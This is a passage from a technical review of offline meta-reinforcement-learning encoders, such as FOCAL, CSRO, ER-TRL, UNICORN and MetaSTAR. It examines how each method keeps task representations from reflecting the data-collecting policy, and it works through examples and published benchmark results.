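The constant b sets the balance between the two cases, n is 2 in recent versions, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The penalty pushes tasks apart strongly only when they are close together. With b = 1 and n = 2, it is 4 when two tasks are 0.5 apart and 0.25 when they are 2 apart.

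The loss removes some information about behaviour. If a dataset contains both clumsy and skilled versions of a policy, the loss pulls their representations together. But it keeps information about any behaviour that differs between datasets, because that information helps to distinguish the tasks.

An encoder can tell tasks apart by behaviour alone, even when the behaviour policies sometimes choose the wrong action. Suppose the policies in the earlier left-or-right example go the correct way 80% of the time, and an encoder records only the direction of each step, as −1 or +1, and averages over 100 steps. The averages are about −0.6 in one task and +0.6 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the squared distance between tasks is more than 100 times the typical squared distance within a task. Although one step is weak evidence, the average separates the datasets almost perfectly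 without using rewards. Learning to use the rewards as well would lower the loss only slightly further.

### Keeping the action and changing the outcome

CORRO, Yuan and Lu's 2022 method, gives the encoder examples that it can't tell apart by behaviour. It starts from a recorded transition (s, a, r, s′) with representation z. A positive example, z⁺, comes from another transition of the same task. The negative examples, z₁⁻ to z_K⁻, come from artificial transitions with the same s and a but a different reward or next state. The loss, known as InfoNCE, is

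−log [exp S(z, z⁺) / (exp S(z, z⁺) + Σₖ exp S(z, zₖ⁻))],

where S measures similarity, for example by the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

An encoder that uses only the state and action gives every negative example the same representation as the original transition, so the negatives are at least as similar to it as the positive is. With 15 negatives, the fraction in the brackets is then at most 1/16, and the loss can't fall below log 16, or about 2.8, unless the encoder also uses the outcome.

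Realistic false outcomes are hard to produce. Gao and colleagues describe two sources, a conditional variational autoencoder and added noise. The autoencoder is a network trained on the pooled datasets to produce plausible outcomes for a given state and action. If several tasks' data cover that state and action, it can produce the outcome of another task. If only one task's data cover them, it will tend to reproduce that task's outcome, making the negative nearly a copy of the original. The encoder is also most likely to use the behaviour shortcut when datasets overlap little, so the autoencoder is weakest where it matters most for CORRO. Adding noise to the reward doesn't require overlap, but it can't train the encoder to recognise differences in physics, and the altered reward may not fit any real task.

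Results are mixed when each task's training data come from a single policy. Jia and colleagues trained agents on such data, then switched to context from unfamiliar policies. On the walker with changed gravity, CORRO's return fell 63%, from 966 to 355, while FOCAL's fell 23%. With changed joint damping, CORRO's return fell 22% and FOCAL's fell 37%.

### A penalty on what z reveals

CSRO, the 2023 method of Gao and colleagues, keeps the FOCAL loss and adds a penalty on the information that z carries about the state and action:

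L = L_FOCAL + λ · I_CLUB(z; (s, a)).

CLUB stands for "contrastive log-ratio upper bound", an estimate of mutual information. To compute it, the encoder first turns each transition in a batch into its own embedding zᵢ. A second network, q(z|s, a), learns to predict that embedding from the state and action alone. The program then measures how much better q predicts the correct embedding than the other embeddings in the batch:

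I_CLUB = meanᵢ [log q(zᵢ|sᵢ, aᵢ) − meanⱼ log q(zⱼ|sᵢ, aᵢ)].

The encoder changes its embeddings to lower both this number and the FOCAL loss. Then q learns to predict the new embeddings, and the cycle repeats. The training is adversarial because the encoder learns to remove the traces of behaviour that q learns to find.

For example, suppose half the transitions go left and half go right, and the embedding is −1 for left and +1 for right. Suppose also that q is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the correct embedding. Half of the embeddings in the batch are at distance 2 from that centre, so their log-probability is 2²/2 = 2 lower than the correct embedding's. The other half equal the correct embedding, so the average difference, which is the estimate, is 1. The true mutual information is 1 bit, which is 0.69 in natural logarithms, so the estimate is above it. If the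 embedding were unrelated to direction, q would make the same prediction for every transition and the penalty would be zero.

A penalty of zero doesn't guarantee that the embedding carries no information about the action. CLUB is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if q matches the true distribution of z, and Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues object that CSRO assumes this distribution is Gaussian. Suppose the embedding after a left move is −1 or +1 with equal probability, while after a right move it is 0 with probability 3/4 and −2 or +2 with probability 1/8 each. The embedding fully determines the direction, but its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 in both cases, so the best Gaussian is the same for both and the penalty is zero. A real encoder may never learn this particular pattern, but training it to reduce the penalty favours encoding information about the action in ways that q cannot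 capture.

Averaging also leaks information about behaviour. CSRO penalises the embedding of each transition, but the policy receives the average over the whole context. Suppose the embedding is +1 after 55% of right moves and 45% of left moves, and −1 otherwise. Each embedding then carries only 0.007 bits about the direction of its move. After 100 moves in one direction, however, the sign of the average correctly identifies that direction about five times in six. The FOCAL term acts on averages, so it can exploit this information even when the penalty on each transition is tiny.

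Gao and colleagues also had to choose the weight λ, which they set to 10 for Half-Cheetah-Vel, 25 for Point-Robot and the robots with varied physics, and 50 for Ant-Goal and the humanoid. As with BRAC's penalty, an offline learner has no returns to guide this choice.

### The encoder's share of the improvement

CSRO's main results combine this encoder with random first steps in each new task, so they don't show what the encoder contributes on its own. Gao and colleagues also ran every method with ordinary exploration, which starts from a randomly drawn z. In that comparison, CSRO and FOCAL differ only in the penalty. The version of BOReL used there has no access to the reward functions.

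| Method | Point-Robot | Half-Cheetah-Vel | Walker, varied physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO | −9.2 ± 0.6 | −68.5 ± 13.9 | 320 ± 38 |
| CORRO | −10.5 ± 3.0 | −92.1 ± 23.2 | 275 ± 74 |
| FOCAL | −14.9 ± 1.1 | −69.5 ± 9.6 | 248 ± 29 |
| Offline PEARL | −17.8 ± 1.5 | −162.8 ± 28.8 | 262 ± 25 |
| BOReL | −23.2 ± 5.8 | −56.1 ± 10.7 | 246 ± 33 |

The penalty clearly helps on Point-Robot. FOCAL scores −4.4 there with stored context, and CSRO's encoder closes a little over half of the gap between −14.9 and that score. CORRO does about as well as CSRO, given how much its runs vary.

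Without its random first steps, CSRO leads FOCAL by only 1 point on Half-Cheetah-Vel, which is well within the noise. With them, it scores −48.4, so nearly all of its published advantage over FOCAL here comes from those steps. BOReL has the best average with ordinary exploration, although its training has no penalty on behaviour. CORRO scores worse than FOCAL.

When physics varies, a penalty on (s, a) could remove useful information, as in the cart example, so it is encouraging that CSRO beats FOCAL by 72 points on the walker over eight seeds. But Qian and colleagues found CSRO far behind FOCAL on their version of the walker, even with stored context. Context shift can't explain that gap, but it could arise if the penalty removes information about the body. Whether it does remains open, because they used three seeds and different data.

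### Making the actions harder to predict

Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues use the action alone as a sign of the behaviour policy. Their method, ER-TRL (entropy regularized task representation learning), starts from the identity

I(z; β) = H(β) − H(β|z).

The offline data fix H(β), so the encoder can lower the mutual information only by raising H(β|z), the uncertainty about the policy's actions once z is known.

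To estimate that uncertainty, ER-TRL trains a generative adversarial network. A generator takes a state, z and random noise, and produces an action. A discriminator tries to tell these actions from recorded ones, and the generator learns to fool it. After training, the generator should produce the range of actions that the data contain for that state and z. The program calculates the covariance matrix Σ of the generated actions and updates the encoder with

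L = −½ log det Σ + λ · L_FOCAL.

A larger determinant means more widely spread actions. Suppose that in some state, one task's policy pushes at about −1 and another's at about +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If z identifies the task, the generator produces only one of these pushes, with a variance of 0.01. If z contains no information about the task, the generator produces both equally often, and the variance rises to 1.01. The new term then falls by ½ log(1.01/0.01), or about 2.3.

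The encoder could also reach a low loss by finding values of z that confuse the generator but still carry information about behaviour. Frequent retraining of the generator limits this, and ER-TRL updates the adversarial networks five times for every encoder update. A generator of this type can also miss part of the data, for instance by producing only the left push, which makes the estimated uncertainty too low.

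ER-TRL avoids CSRO's Gaussian model of z but models the actions as Gaussian. In the example, the true entropy rises by only 0.69, not 2.3, because two narrow peaks are more predictable than one broad bell curve. A Gaussian has the highest possible entropy for a given covariance, so the formula gives an upper bound on H(β|z), and raising that bound does not guarantee that the entropy itself rises. The method's theory therefore supports the aim of raising the entropy better than it supports using this formula to do so.

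The experiments cover eight families, with 20 training tasks and five seeds. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues scale the returns so that a random agent scores 0 and an expert 100. These are the averages on new tasks within the training range, with stored context and then with the agent's own:

| Test-bed | FOCAL | CSRO | ER-TRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-Vel | 93 → 86 | 94 → 89 | 96 → 92 |
| Ant-Goal | 94 → 77 | 95 → 81 | 108 → 93 |
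| Ant-Dir | 61 → 42 | 65 → 55 | 69 → 54 |
| Humanoid-Dir | 62 → 54 | 56 → 52 | 71 → 61 |
| Hopper-Mass | 79 → 86 | 84 → 89 | 99 → 100 |
| Hopper-Friction | 81 → 74 | 83 → 82 | 87 → 93 |
| Walker-Mass | 54 → 39 | 55 → 46 | 78 → 71 |
| Walker-Friction | 48 → 39 | 49 → 46 | 64 → 56 |

With its own context, ER-TRL scores highest of these three methods on every test-bed except Ant-Dir, where CSRO is slightly ahead. Offline PEARL beats all three on Humanoid-Dir, with a score of 67.

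Much of ER-TRL's lead has little to do with context shift, however, because it also leads with stored context, by 23 points over FOCAL on Walker-Mass. When the context comes from the agent itself instead, FOCAL loses 9.1 points on average, ER-TRL 6.4 and CSRO 5.1. On Ant-Goal, where behaviour differs strongly between tasks, ER-TRL loses 15 points and FOCAL 17. ER-TRL is the better method in these tests, but the entropy term seems to help mainly by making z more useful in general, and only partly by making it robust to a change in the source of the context.

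The FOCAL term is still essential. When Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues removed it, returns fell sharply, most of all in task families where the reward varies. Different tasks in those families call for different actions, so training an encoder only to make actions unpredictable favours discarding information about the task.

### One policy in every simulated task

All these losses use only the behaviour already in the datasets. ReDA (Jia and colleagues) generates new behaviour to train the encoder on. It is designed for tasks that have different physics but the same reward function, where the data comes from only a few policies.

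ReDA first fits several dynamics models to each task's dataset. A separate adversarial policy then acts in these models, starting from states drawn from the pooled datasets. Its reward is the ordinary task reward plus a bonus for steps that make z less typical of its task, minus a penalty where the models are uncertain. ReDA trains the encoder on the resulting trajectories with InfoNCE, alternating between updates to the encoder and the adversarial policy. Finally, it freezes the encoder and trains the agent's policy on the real data.

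The adversarial policy doesn't receive z or the task's identity, so the same policy acts in every simulated task. This removes the policy term, and the encoder has to rely on how the body responds. The method resembles Dorfman and colleagues' policy replaying, but it uses learned models instead of the real environments. Each model can be wrong in states that its task's data never covered.

Jia and colleagues tested whether the adversary matters by replacing it with random policies, and by leaving out the simulated data altogether. These are returns on the two-legged walker with context from unfamiliar policies:

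| Varied property, policies per task | FOCAL | ReDA without simulated data | ReDA with random policies | Full ReDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, 1 | 972 | 834 | 1,198 | 1,350 |
| Gravity, 3 | 1,331 | 1,136 | 1,269 | 1,336 |
| Gravity, 5 | 2,319 | 1,349 | 1,220 | 2,421 |
| Damping, 1 | 2,142 | 2,607 | 3,186 | 3,275 |
| Damping, 3 | 1,619 | 1,773 | 2,846 | 3,236 |
| Damping, 5 | 1,943 | 1,642 | 1,566 | 2,244 |

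With one policy per task, random behaviour in the learned models provides 70% of the gain from simulated data under changed gravity and 87% under changed damping. This suggests that most of the gain there comes from shared behaviour across tasks, and the adversary adds a little. With five policies per task, random behaviour is slightly worse than no simulated data, and only the adversary helps.

ReDA's lead over FOCAL is large for damping with one or three policies, but for gravity with three or five policies it is far smaller than the standard deviations of 300 to 400 points. With one policy per task, ReDA's return under changed gravity falls by 22% when context from unfamiliar policies replaces its own, about the same as FOCAL's 23%. The encoder also has only three training tasks to distinguish in each family, with gravity or damping at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the normal value.

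### Comparing each task with its neighbours

He, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization in Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Cross-task Contexts*, argue that earlier encoders treat every pair of tasks as equally different. Their method, CTMRL, keeps a codebook, a short list of N vectors that each stand for a group of similar tasks. Each z joins the code C with the most similar direction, and the code moves towards it:

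C_new = (1 − η) C_old + ηz,

where η is a small learning rate. From time to time, ordinary clustering of all the training tasks' representations refines the codes.

CTMRL uses an InfoNCE loss to push apart tasks in the same group, which share a code, so the encoder concentrates on separating the tasks it is most likely to confuse. It also trains networks to predict rewards and next states, once from z and once from the code alone, so that each code has to capture what its tasks have in common.

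CTMRL does not directly remove the influence of behaviour. Its negative examples are real trajectories from other tasks, with their own states and actions, so an encoder can still separate them by behaviour. The grouping may reduce this reliance on behaviour, because policies for two similar target speeds probably produce similar movements, which makes rewards more useful for telling the tasks apart.

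He and colleagues compared CTMRL with seven methods over six seeds. They call the new test tasks "out-of-distribution", but the term there means only that the agent did not train on them. These are the average returns on the six test-beds with dense rewards:

| Test-bed | CTMRL | ER-TRL | CSRO | CORRO | Best of four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah-Vel | −108.3 | −125.9 | −126.7 | −124.9 | −121.8 |
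| Point-Robot | −4.81 | −4.81 | −4.78 | −5.82 | −4.76 |
| Point-Robot with wind | −5.7 | −6.8 | −16.0 | −12.2 | −5.6 |
| Hopper | 349 | 345 | 349 | 257 | 314 |
| Walker | 333 | 317 | 317 | 319 | 320 |
| Ant-Goal | −379 | −616 | −524 | −615 | −417 |

CTMRL's lead is convincing only on Ant-Goal. On Half-Cheetah-Vel, it depends on the size of the codebook. CTMRL scores −108.3 with 16 codes, but −151.5 with two and −128.0 with 32, both worse than all three older encoders in the table. For each test-bed, the headline figures use the codebook size that scored best on the test tasks, or one very close to it.

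Removing any one component on Ant-Goal leaves a score between −382 and −415, far ahead of CSRO, so the ablations don't explain that result either. The advantage may come from a combination of components, or from something all the variants share, such as predicting outcomes from z.

### The older encoders as baselines in 2026

Newer comparisons don't confirm the apparent ranking of these encoders. In Qian and colleagues' online tests, CSRO averaged no higher than FOCAL on any of the eight test-beds. On Ant-Dir, CORRO did best of the older encoders, scoring 149 against 115 for FOCAL and 109 for CSRO. In a separate experiment, Qian and colleagues trained on only part of the task range and measured the final episode on new tasks within that part. CSRO beat FOCAL on Ant-Dir (143 to 75) but lost on Cheetah-Vel (−223 to −164).

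ER-TRL's ranking against CSRO also reversed. It beat CSRO on Ant-Goal in its own paper but lost to it by 92 points in He and colleagues' tests. These experiments use different datasets and task ranges, and He and colleagues warn that their shared datasets may change how the baselines perform. A behaviour penalty can help a great deal, as it did on Point-Robot, but no encoder here leads consistently across experiments.

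Newer methods still use the older losses as components. MetaSTAR adds the FOCAL loss to its world model, and Jeong and colleagues use CSRO's combination of FOCAL and CLUB as the encoder of their October 2026 method, PLATO. They argue that a cleaner representation alone won't prepare a policy for tasks outside the training range.

### Clusters and invariance

Several of these papers support their claims with t-SNE plots, which project z into two dimensions and colour each point by task. Tight, separate clusters don't establish that z represents only the task, because the FOCAL loss directly trains for such clusters, and on stored data an encoder that recognises only behaviour would produce them too. Gao and colleagues' plots are more informative because the agent collected the contexts itself, after random first steps. But all the points came from one exploration procedure, so the plots can't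 show whether z would stay the same under another.

Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues check this more quantitatively by fitting a simple regression from z to the true task parameter, such as the target direction. On Ant-Dir, the typical error is 0.61 radians for FOCAL, 0.49 for CSRO and 0.45 for ER-TRL. On Cheetah-Vel, however, ER-TRL's error is slightly higher than FOCAL's. The regression measures how much information z contains about the task, but if the transitions come from policies trained on those tasks, a z that encodes the direction of movement would also do well.

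Testing for invariance requires contexts collected by different policies in the same task. Jia and colleagues do this with their two pendulums. They encode context from an unfamiliar normal-gravity policy, then divide its average squared distance from the normal-gravity training representations by its average squared distance from the doubled-gravity ones. A ratio near zero means that the encoder places the context with the correct gravity despite the new policy. Only ReDA comes close to zero, though with two tasks this is a small test. It could be extended to larger families by training a classifier to predict, within one task, which policy collected the context behind each z.

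Even an invariant z might not describe how a task works. An encoder could ignore the collector and form perfect clusters by giving each training task an arbitrary label, but those labels would contain nothing about how a new task resembles the old ones. Nakhaei and colleagues make the related criticism that contrastive encoders learn to tell tasks apart but fail to identify each task's dynamics. They instead train z to predict what happens next. The two approaches overlap, however. Zhang and colleagues treat CORRO's contrastive objective as equivalent, in the offline setting, to reconstructing outcomes from z.

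## Encoders trained to predict transitions and rewards

An encoder can also learn to improve the predictions of a second network, the decoder, which takes a state, an action and z and outputs the reward and next state. Because the decoder already has the state and action, z can improve the prediction only by adding information about how the task responds to them. Most methods of this kind also keep a contrastive loss.

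### What the decoder gains from z

In the left-or-right example, a move has a reward of 1 if its direction matches the task, and the behaviour policy goes the correct way 80% of the time. The decoder receives the direction of a move and predicts its reward. If z is constant, it can only predict a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. A z that identifies the task removes this uncertainty, so adding a record of who collected the data can't lower the loss further.

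However, the loss depends only on how useful z is to the decoder, not on how the encoder computed it. Over 100 steps, the average direction identifies the training task almost perfectly. An encoder that ignores rewards can therefore output a z for "left task" or "right task", and the decoder can predict nearly every recorded reward from it. This encoder still fails when an explorer goes the wrong way.

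Narrow data also weaken the training signal for z. If the policy always goes the correct way, every recorded reward is 1 and a decoder with a constant z makes no errors. If it goes the correct way 99% of the time, z can remove only 0.08 bits of uncertainty. A purely predictive encoder may therefore learn almost nothing, while FOCAL would still learn a z that separates these datasets, though it might separate them by behaviour.

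One advantage of training an encoder on prediction is that it encourages similar tasks to have similar representations. Target speeds of 1.0 and 1.1, for example, give almost the same reward for the same step, so a smooth decoder works best if their representations are close. FOCAL's loss doesn't encourage this. The difference can be small in practice, since Qian and colleagues found that most methods, including the contrastive ones, placed similar speeds close together on Cheetah-Vel.

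### Reconstructing one step

The self-supervised version of UNICORN, which Li and colleagues call UNICORN-SS, adds a decoder to FOCAL. Its loss is

L = −log p(r, s′|s, a, z) + [α/(1 − α)] · L_FOCAL,

where p is the probability the decoder gives to the recorded outcome. If the decoder outputs a bell curve of fixed width, the first term is a squared prediction error. Setting α to 0 leaves only reconstruction, and moving it towards 1 approaches FOCAL. The policy and critic train with BRAC, and their losses don't change the encoder.

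As Li and colleagues write the loss, the encoder infers z from the same transition that the decoder reconstructs, so it could copy the reward into z. This would produce the useless representation from the earlier table of candidates. The FOCAL term discourages copying because a copied reward varies within a task.

Their results on Ant-Dir fit this explanation. Each row lists two returns, the first with stored context from the test task and the second with context from policies trained on many tasks.

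| Encoder loss | Stored context | Many tasks' policies |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 220 | 200 |
| Reconstruction and FOCAL | 267 | 236 |
| FOCAL only | 217 | 173 |

The combination does best in both columns. When the policies change, reconstruction alone loses 9%, the combination 12%, and FOCAL 20%. The standard deviations are between 9 and 29 points, so these results only mildly support the idea that prediction makes an encoder less sensitive to which policy collected the data.

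Li and colleagues also added a penalty that pulls the distribution of z towards a standard normal distribution, to limit how much information z could store. With the strongest penalty, one reconstruction-only score fell from 220 to 162 and the other from 200 to 143. The gap between them hardly changed, so the penalty seems to have removed useful information without making the encoder more robust.

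### Contexts from every saved policy

The second column of that table comes from a demanding test. Li and colleagues saved each behaviour policy at intervals during its training, from random to expert level. In every test task, they ran the saved policies from all the tasks, gave the agent each resulting context, and averaged its returns. They trained on 20 tasks per family with six seeds.

Another version, UNICORN-SUP, replaces the decoder with a classifier trained to identify the training task from z. Each cell in the next table gives the return with stored context, followed by the return with the saved policies' contexts. In HalfCheetah-Dir, the cheetah runs forwards or backwards.

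| Test-bed | UNICORN-SS | UNICORN-SUP | CSRO | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Dir | 1307 → 1296 | 1296 → 1130 | 1180 → 458 | 1186 → 861 |
| HalfCheetah-Vel | −22 → −94 | −25 → −91 | −28 → −102 | −22 → −97 |
| Ant-Dir | 267 → 236 | 250 → 239 | 276 → 233 | 217 → 173 |
| Hopper-Param | 316 → 304 | 312 → 302 | 310 → 301 | 302 → 297 |
| Walker-Param | 419 → 407 | 322 → 312 | 310 → 279 | 308 → 286 |
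| Reach | 2775 → 2604 | 2681 → 2641 | 2720 → 2801 | 2424 → 2316 |

On HalfCheetah-Dir the decoder clearly helps. UNICORN-SS loses less than 1% of its return there, while FOCAL loses 27% and CSRO 61%. The decoder also helped when Li and colleagues used a decision transformer, a sequence model that imitates recorded actions, as the policy. Its return fell from 1209 to 652 with FOCAL's loss alone, but only from 1233 to 1186 with the reconstruction term added.

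Elsewhere the advantage is much smaller than the "significant margin" that Li and colleagues describe. On HalfCheetah-Vel, UNICORN-SS loses 72 points and FOCAL loses 75. Yuan and Lu's supervised encoder lost almost nothing in a similar test, so the target speed can probably be inferred from the contexts, and UNICORN's encoder fails to infer it. The classifier's results also fit the theory poorly, because it loses less than UNICORN-SS on five of the six test-beds even though it does not predict outcomes and can recognise tasks by behaviour.

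Li and colleagues repeated the Ant-Dir test with training data from policies of a single quality. With expert data, where an encoder should be most likely to rely on the shortcut, UNICORN-SS fell from 279 to 262 when the context came from unfamiliar policies, while FOCAL rose from 229 to 246. Both changes are within the noise, and neither encoder showed the collapse one would expect from the log-odds account. CORRO scored below zero in both tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to its generator of false outcomes, which needs the tasks' data to overlap.

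### Choosing z by likelihood

UNICORN uses its decoder to train the encoder and then relies on the encoder alone to read a new context. BATI (behaviour-agnostic task inference), the 2025 method of Ma and colleagues, uses the predictive model itself to infer the task. In the notation used here, it looks for

ẑ = argmax_z Σⱼ log p(rⱼ, s′ⱼ|sⱼ, aⱼ, z),

the z under which the model finds the observed outcomes most likely. This is maximum likelihood estimation. A program can carry it out by scoring a set of candidate values of z, or by adjusting z step by step to raise the sum.

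The formula leaves out the probabilities of the collector's actions, so in the earlier example of five left moves it favours the right task by 243 to 1. Ma and colleagues report that on MuJoCo tasks BATI handles contexts from unfamiliar policies and outperforms other methods, even when the environment is very noisy. Noise is a good test because a single noisy transition is weak evidence, so the method has to combine many.

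The collector can still cause errors through the model, which learned from the same offline data. Suppose the agent is in task B, where a left move earns a reward of 0, and B's data contain very few left moves. With B's z, the model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.3. With A's z, it predicts 0.2, the correct reward for a left move in task A. If the model assigns both predictions a standard deviation of 0.1, each observed reward of 0 favours A by about 12 to 1, and five of them favour A by about 270,000 to 1. The agent again infers the wrong task, this time because the model extrapolated badly.

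Inference would work better if the model accounted for its own uncertainty. If it gave its prediction for left moves in B a standard deviation of 0.3, each move would favour B by about 1.5 to 1. Maximum likelihood inference therefore relies on the model instead of the encoder, and the model needs sensible uncertainty estimates wherever the explorer might go.

The method also cannot recover information that is missing from the context. In Point-Robot, rewards collected along one straight line fit two goals equally well, so both goals have the same likelihood.

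### Predicting several steps ahead

Nakhaei and colleagues argue that one-step prediction is too short-sighted, because some differences between tasks only become clear over time. Their method also avoids predicting raw states. An observation encoder F turns each state s into a latent state x, a vector of 512 numbers, and a dynamics network D predicts the next latent state from x, the action and z. The loss is

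L = Σₕ γʰ (‖D(x̂ₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ, z) − xₜ₊ₕ₊₁‖² + (R(x̂ₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ, z) − rₜ₊ₕ)²),

summed from h = 0 to H − 1, with H = 5. R here is a network that predicts the reward. The prediction starts from the real latent state, x̂ₜ = F(sₜ). After that, D receives its own last prediction as input, and never the true state. The target x comes from a slowly updated copy of F. Nakhaei and colleagues call this temporal consistency.

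The earlier cart example shows why predicting several steps helps. If a force of 1 newton pushes each of two carts from rest, the 1-kilogram cart gains 0.1 metres per second in every tenth-of-a-second step, and the 2-kilogram cart gains 0.05. A model that uses the wrong cart's mass is off by 0.05 metres per second after one step and by 0.25 after five, so its squared error grows 25-fold. A one-step model starts again from the recorded speed each time, so its error stays at 0.05. Predicting further ahead therefore increases the error caused by a wrong z, but it also makes training less stable, and Nakhaei and colleagues found that performance dropped when H became too large.

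Predicting latent states is risky because F could map every state to the same x, which D could predict perfectly, making the first term zero. The reward term discourages this, since a constant x would carry no information about rewards. Nakhaei and colleagues usually add an InfoNCE loss so that z differs between tasks. The policy and critic take x in place of s and train with IQL.

### Three sources of value error

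Nakhaei and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's real value and its value inside the learned model:

|V(s) − V̂(x)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)².

ε_R is the error in rewards and ε_P the error in transitions. Each is the sum of three parts:

- abstraction error, which arises when F gives similar latent states to states with different futures
- model error, the inaccuracy that would remain in the latent dynamics and rewards even if the networks knew the true task
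- task error, the change in the predictions when z takes the place of the true task

The proof compares the real task with an ideal latent version of it, then with the learned model given the true task, and finally with the learned model given z. Each comparison adds one part.

The split is useful, but the bound is not very informative for a model trained with the squared error above. ε_P sums the absolute differences in probability over all next latent states. The test tasks are deterministic, so the true next state has probability 1. If D predicts a single point that is even slightly different, the sum is 2. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the bound is then 19,800, although two values cannot differ by more than 200.

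The main published results come from a variant whose latent states are discrete codes, with D giving a probability to each code. The bound can be informative for this variant. For example, a model that gives the correct code a probability of 0.999 has a difference of 0.002, which contributes 19.8 to the bound. The variant also outperformed the squared-error version on some tasks, such as Cheetah-Speed, where it scored 764 against 645.

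To estimate the three parts, Nakhaei and colleagues trained extra networks that received the true task label. Task error was the largest part in most of their experiments, which supports the focus on z. They report that the three parts add up to at least the model's total prediction error, which the triangle inequality guarantees for any networks. They measured the errors on the training transitions, so the estimates don't include the extra task error that arises when the agent supplies its own context.

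### How much the latent states explain

Nakhaei and colleagues judge z partly by how well it matches the true factors that vary between tasks. Three of their task families vary both a robot's body length and its target speed. Each cell in the table gives disentanglement, then informativeness. Disentanglement is high if each number in z relates to only one factor, and informativeness is high if z allows accurate predictions of both factors.

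| Encoder loss | Cheetah | Finger | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 0.33, 0.82 | 0.36, 0.70 | 0.33, 0.83 |
| One-step reconstruction | 0.36, 0.54 | 0.25, 0.57 | 0.20, 0.38 |
| Temporal consistency | 0.45, 0.87 | 0.41, 0.70 | 0.39, 0.75 |
| Temporal consistency and InfoNCE | 0.50, 0.89 | 0.46, 0.82 | 0.40, 0.84 |

Temporal consistency is far better than one-step reconstruction, but its gain in information over FOCAL is much smaller, and practically zero on the walker. These scores have the same weakness as the regressions on z discussed earlier, because an encoder that recognised each task's behaviour could also score well.

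In the online test on new tasks within the training range, temporal consistency with InfoNCE had the highest average return on all nine MuJoCo and DeepMind Control test-beds, ahead of FOCAL, CSRO and UNICORN. But the older methods worked with raw states, so Nakhaei and colleagues ran a fairer test in which every method used latent states from the same kind of world model (a learned simulator of the environment) and only the encoder's loss differed. The first column below comes from the original comparison and the others from the fairer one.

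| Test-bed | FOCAL, raw states | FOCAL | InfoNCE | Temporal consistency | Temporal consistency and InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Dir | 804 | 842 | 858 | 488 | 863 |
| Cheetah-Speed | 516 | 721 | 727 | 395 | 764 |
| Finger-Speed | 610 | 790 | 958 | 706 | 967 |
| Walker-Speed | 769 | 623 | 842 | 522 | 836 |
| Cheetah, length and speed | 852 | 940 | 938 | 942 | 945 |
| Walker, length and speed | 875 | 930 | 948 | 905 | 935 |

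Most of the improvement over the original FOCAL comes from the latent states and from InfoNCE. Adding temporal consistency to InfoNCE changes little. Nakhaei and colleagues call its effect insignificant within the training range but find more benefit on tasks outside it.

Temporal consistency alone fails badly in the first four families, where tasks differ only in their rewards. Nakhaei and colleagues say it doesn't separate such tasks well enough. The data may be part of the reason. A cheetah moving steadily at 8 metres per second probably appears mostly in the data for targets near 8, where it earns a high reward, so the decoder can predict much of the reward from the state alone and gains little from z. This is a milder form of the case where an expert always goes the correct way.

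Nakhaei and colleagues also tested UNICORN-SS with raw states and context the agent gathered itself. It beat FOCAL on only four of the nine test-beds. In Qian and colleagues' online tests, UNICORN-SS averaged higher than FOCAL on all four dense-reward families, though by just 1 point on Cheetah-Vel. One-step reconstruction doesn't seem to help reliably once the agent has to gather its own data.

### A world model with a task token

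MetaSTAR is the most elaborate of these methods. At each step, its world model compresses the current state and previous reward, (sₜ, rₜ₋₁), into a random latent vector eₜ. A Transformer, a network that lets each item in a sequence draw on earlier ones, takes the sequence of latent vectors and actions (e₁, a₁, e₂, a₂, …) and outputs a summary hₜ of the history at each step. One small network uses hₜ to predict the distribution of the next latent vector, and another predicts whether the episode will continue.

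MetaSTAR obtains z by adding a task token, a learned vector, to the end of the sequence. The token gathers information from the whole history, and a small additional network turns the result into z. The training loss combines the error in reconstructing each observation, the mismatch between predicted and actual latent vectors, and the FOCAL loss on z.

The world model also produces extra training data for the policy. It takes eight real transitions from a dataset, then continues from the last one using actions chosen by the current policy. Qian and colleagues call this contextual imagination. The imagined part is one step long on dense-reward tasks and four or eight steps long on sparse-reward tasks. The critic learns from both real and imagined transitions, and the conservative penalty from CQL lowers its values for states and actions that the policy reaches inside the model.

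Qian and colleagues say that starting from real context reduces MDP ambiguity, which should make it easier to identify which task is being imagined, if the data allow it. But the eight transitions come from the same dataset, so they can't supply an outcome that the dataset lacks.

### Results with dense rewards

MetaSTAR stands out on Ant-Dir. In the online test it scores 230 ± 42, against 149 ± 39 for CORRO, the next best method, and 140 ± 36 for UNICORN. Its lead over UNICORN grows from 26 points with stored context to 90 with context the agent gathers itself. MetaSTAR's random first steps might help with gathering context, although CSRO, which also begins with random actions according to Qian and colleagues, scores 109.

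MetaSTAR does less well on the other dense-reward task families. It scores slightly below UNICORN on Cheetah-Vel (−60 to −56) and Hopper-Param, and its lead on Walker-Param is within the noise. In a separate experiment, where agents trained on the middle of the speed range and only the last of five episodes was scored, MetaSTAR beat UNICORN on Cheetah-Vel for new speeds within that range (−53 to −68). Its larger advantages are on tasks with sparse rewards.

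Qian and colleagues tested MetaSTAR with parts removed. Returns generally fell without the world-model loss, most visibly on Ant-Dir and the sparse tasks, and fell in many settings without conservative policy optimisation. Removing both usually lowered them most. This is good evidence that the full system works better than the reduced versions, but weaker evidence that the world model improves z, because a world model without its training loss also can't produce useful imagined data. Using a trained world model to generate imagined data while removing its influence on the encoder would separate the two effects.

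On Hopper-Param, however, removing conservative optimisation slightly raised the return. Qian and colleagues suggest that the recorded data were informative enough there, and that imagined transitions added bias. That explanation works only if the ablation removed the imagined data along with the penalty. If it removed only the penalty, the policy would still have trained on the biased data, and it is more likely that the penalty was too strong. A stronger penalty did hurt on Cheetah-Vel, where raising its weight from the usual 0.5 to 5 clearly lowered the online return.

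Starting imagination from eight real transitions also worked better than starting from one on Cheetah-Vel, especially in the online test. Training the method on Ant-Dir took 15.2 hours, compared with 10.8 for UNICORN on the same graphics card.

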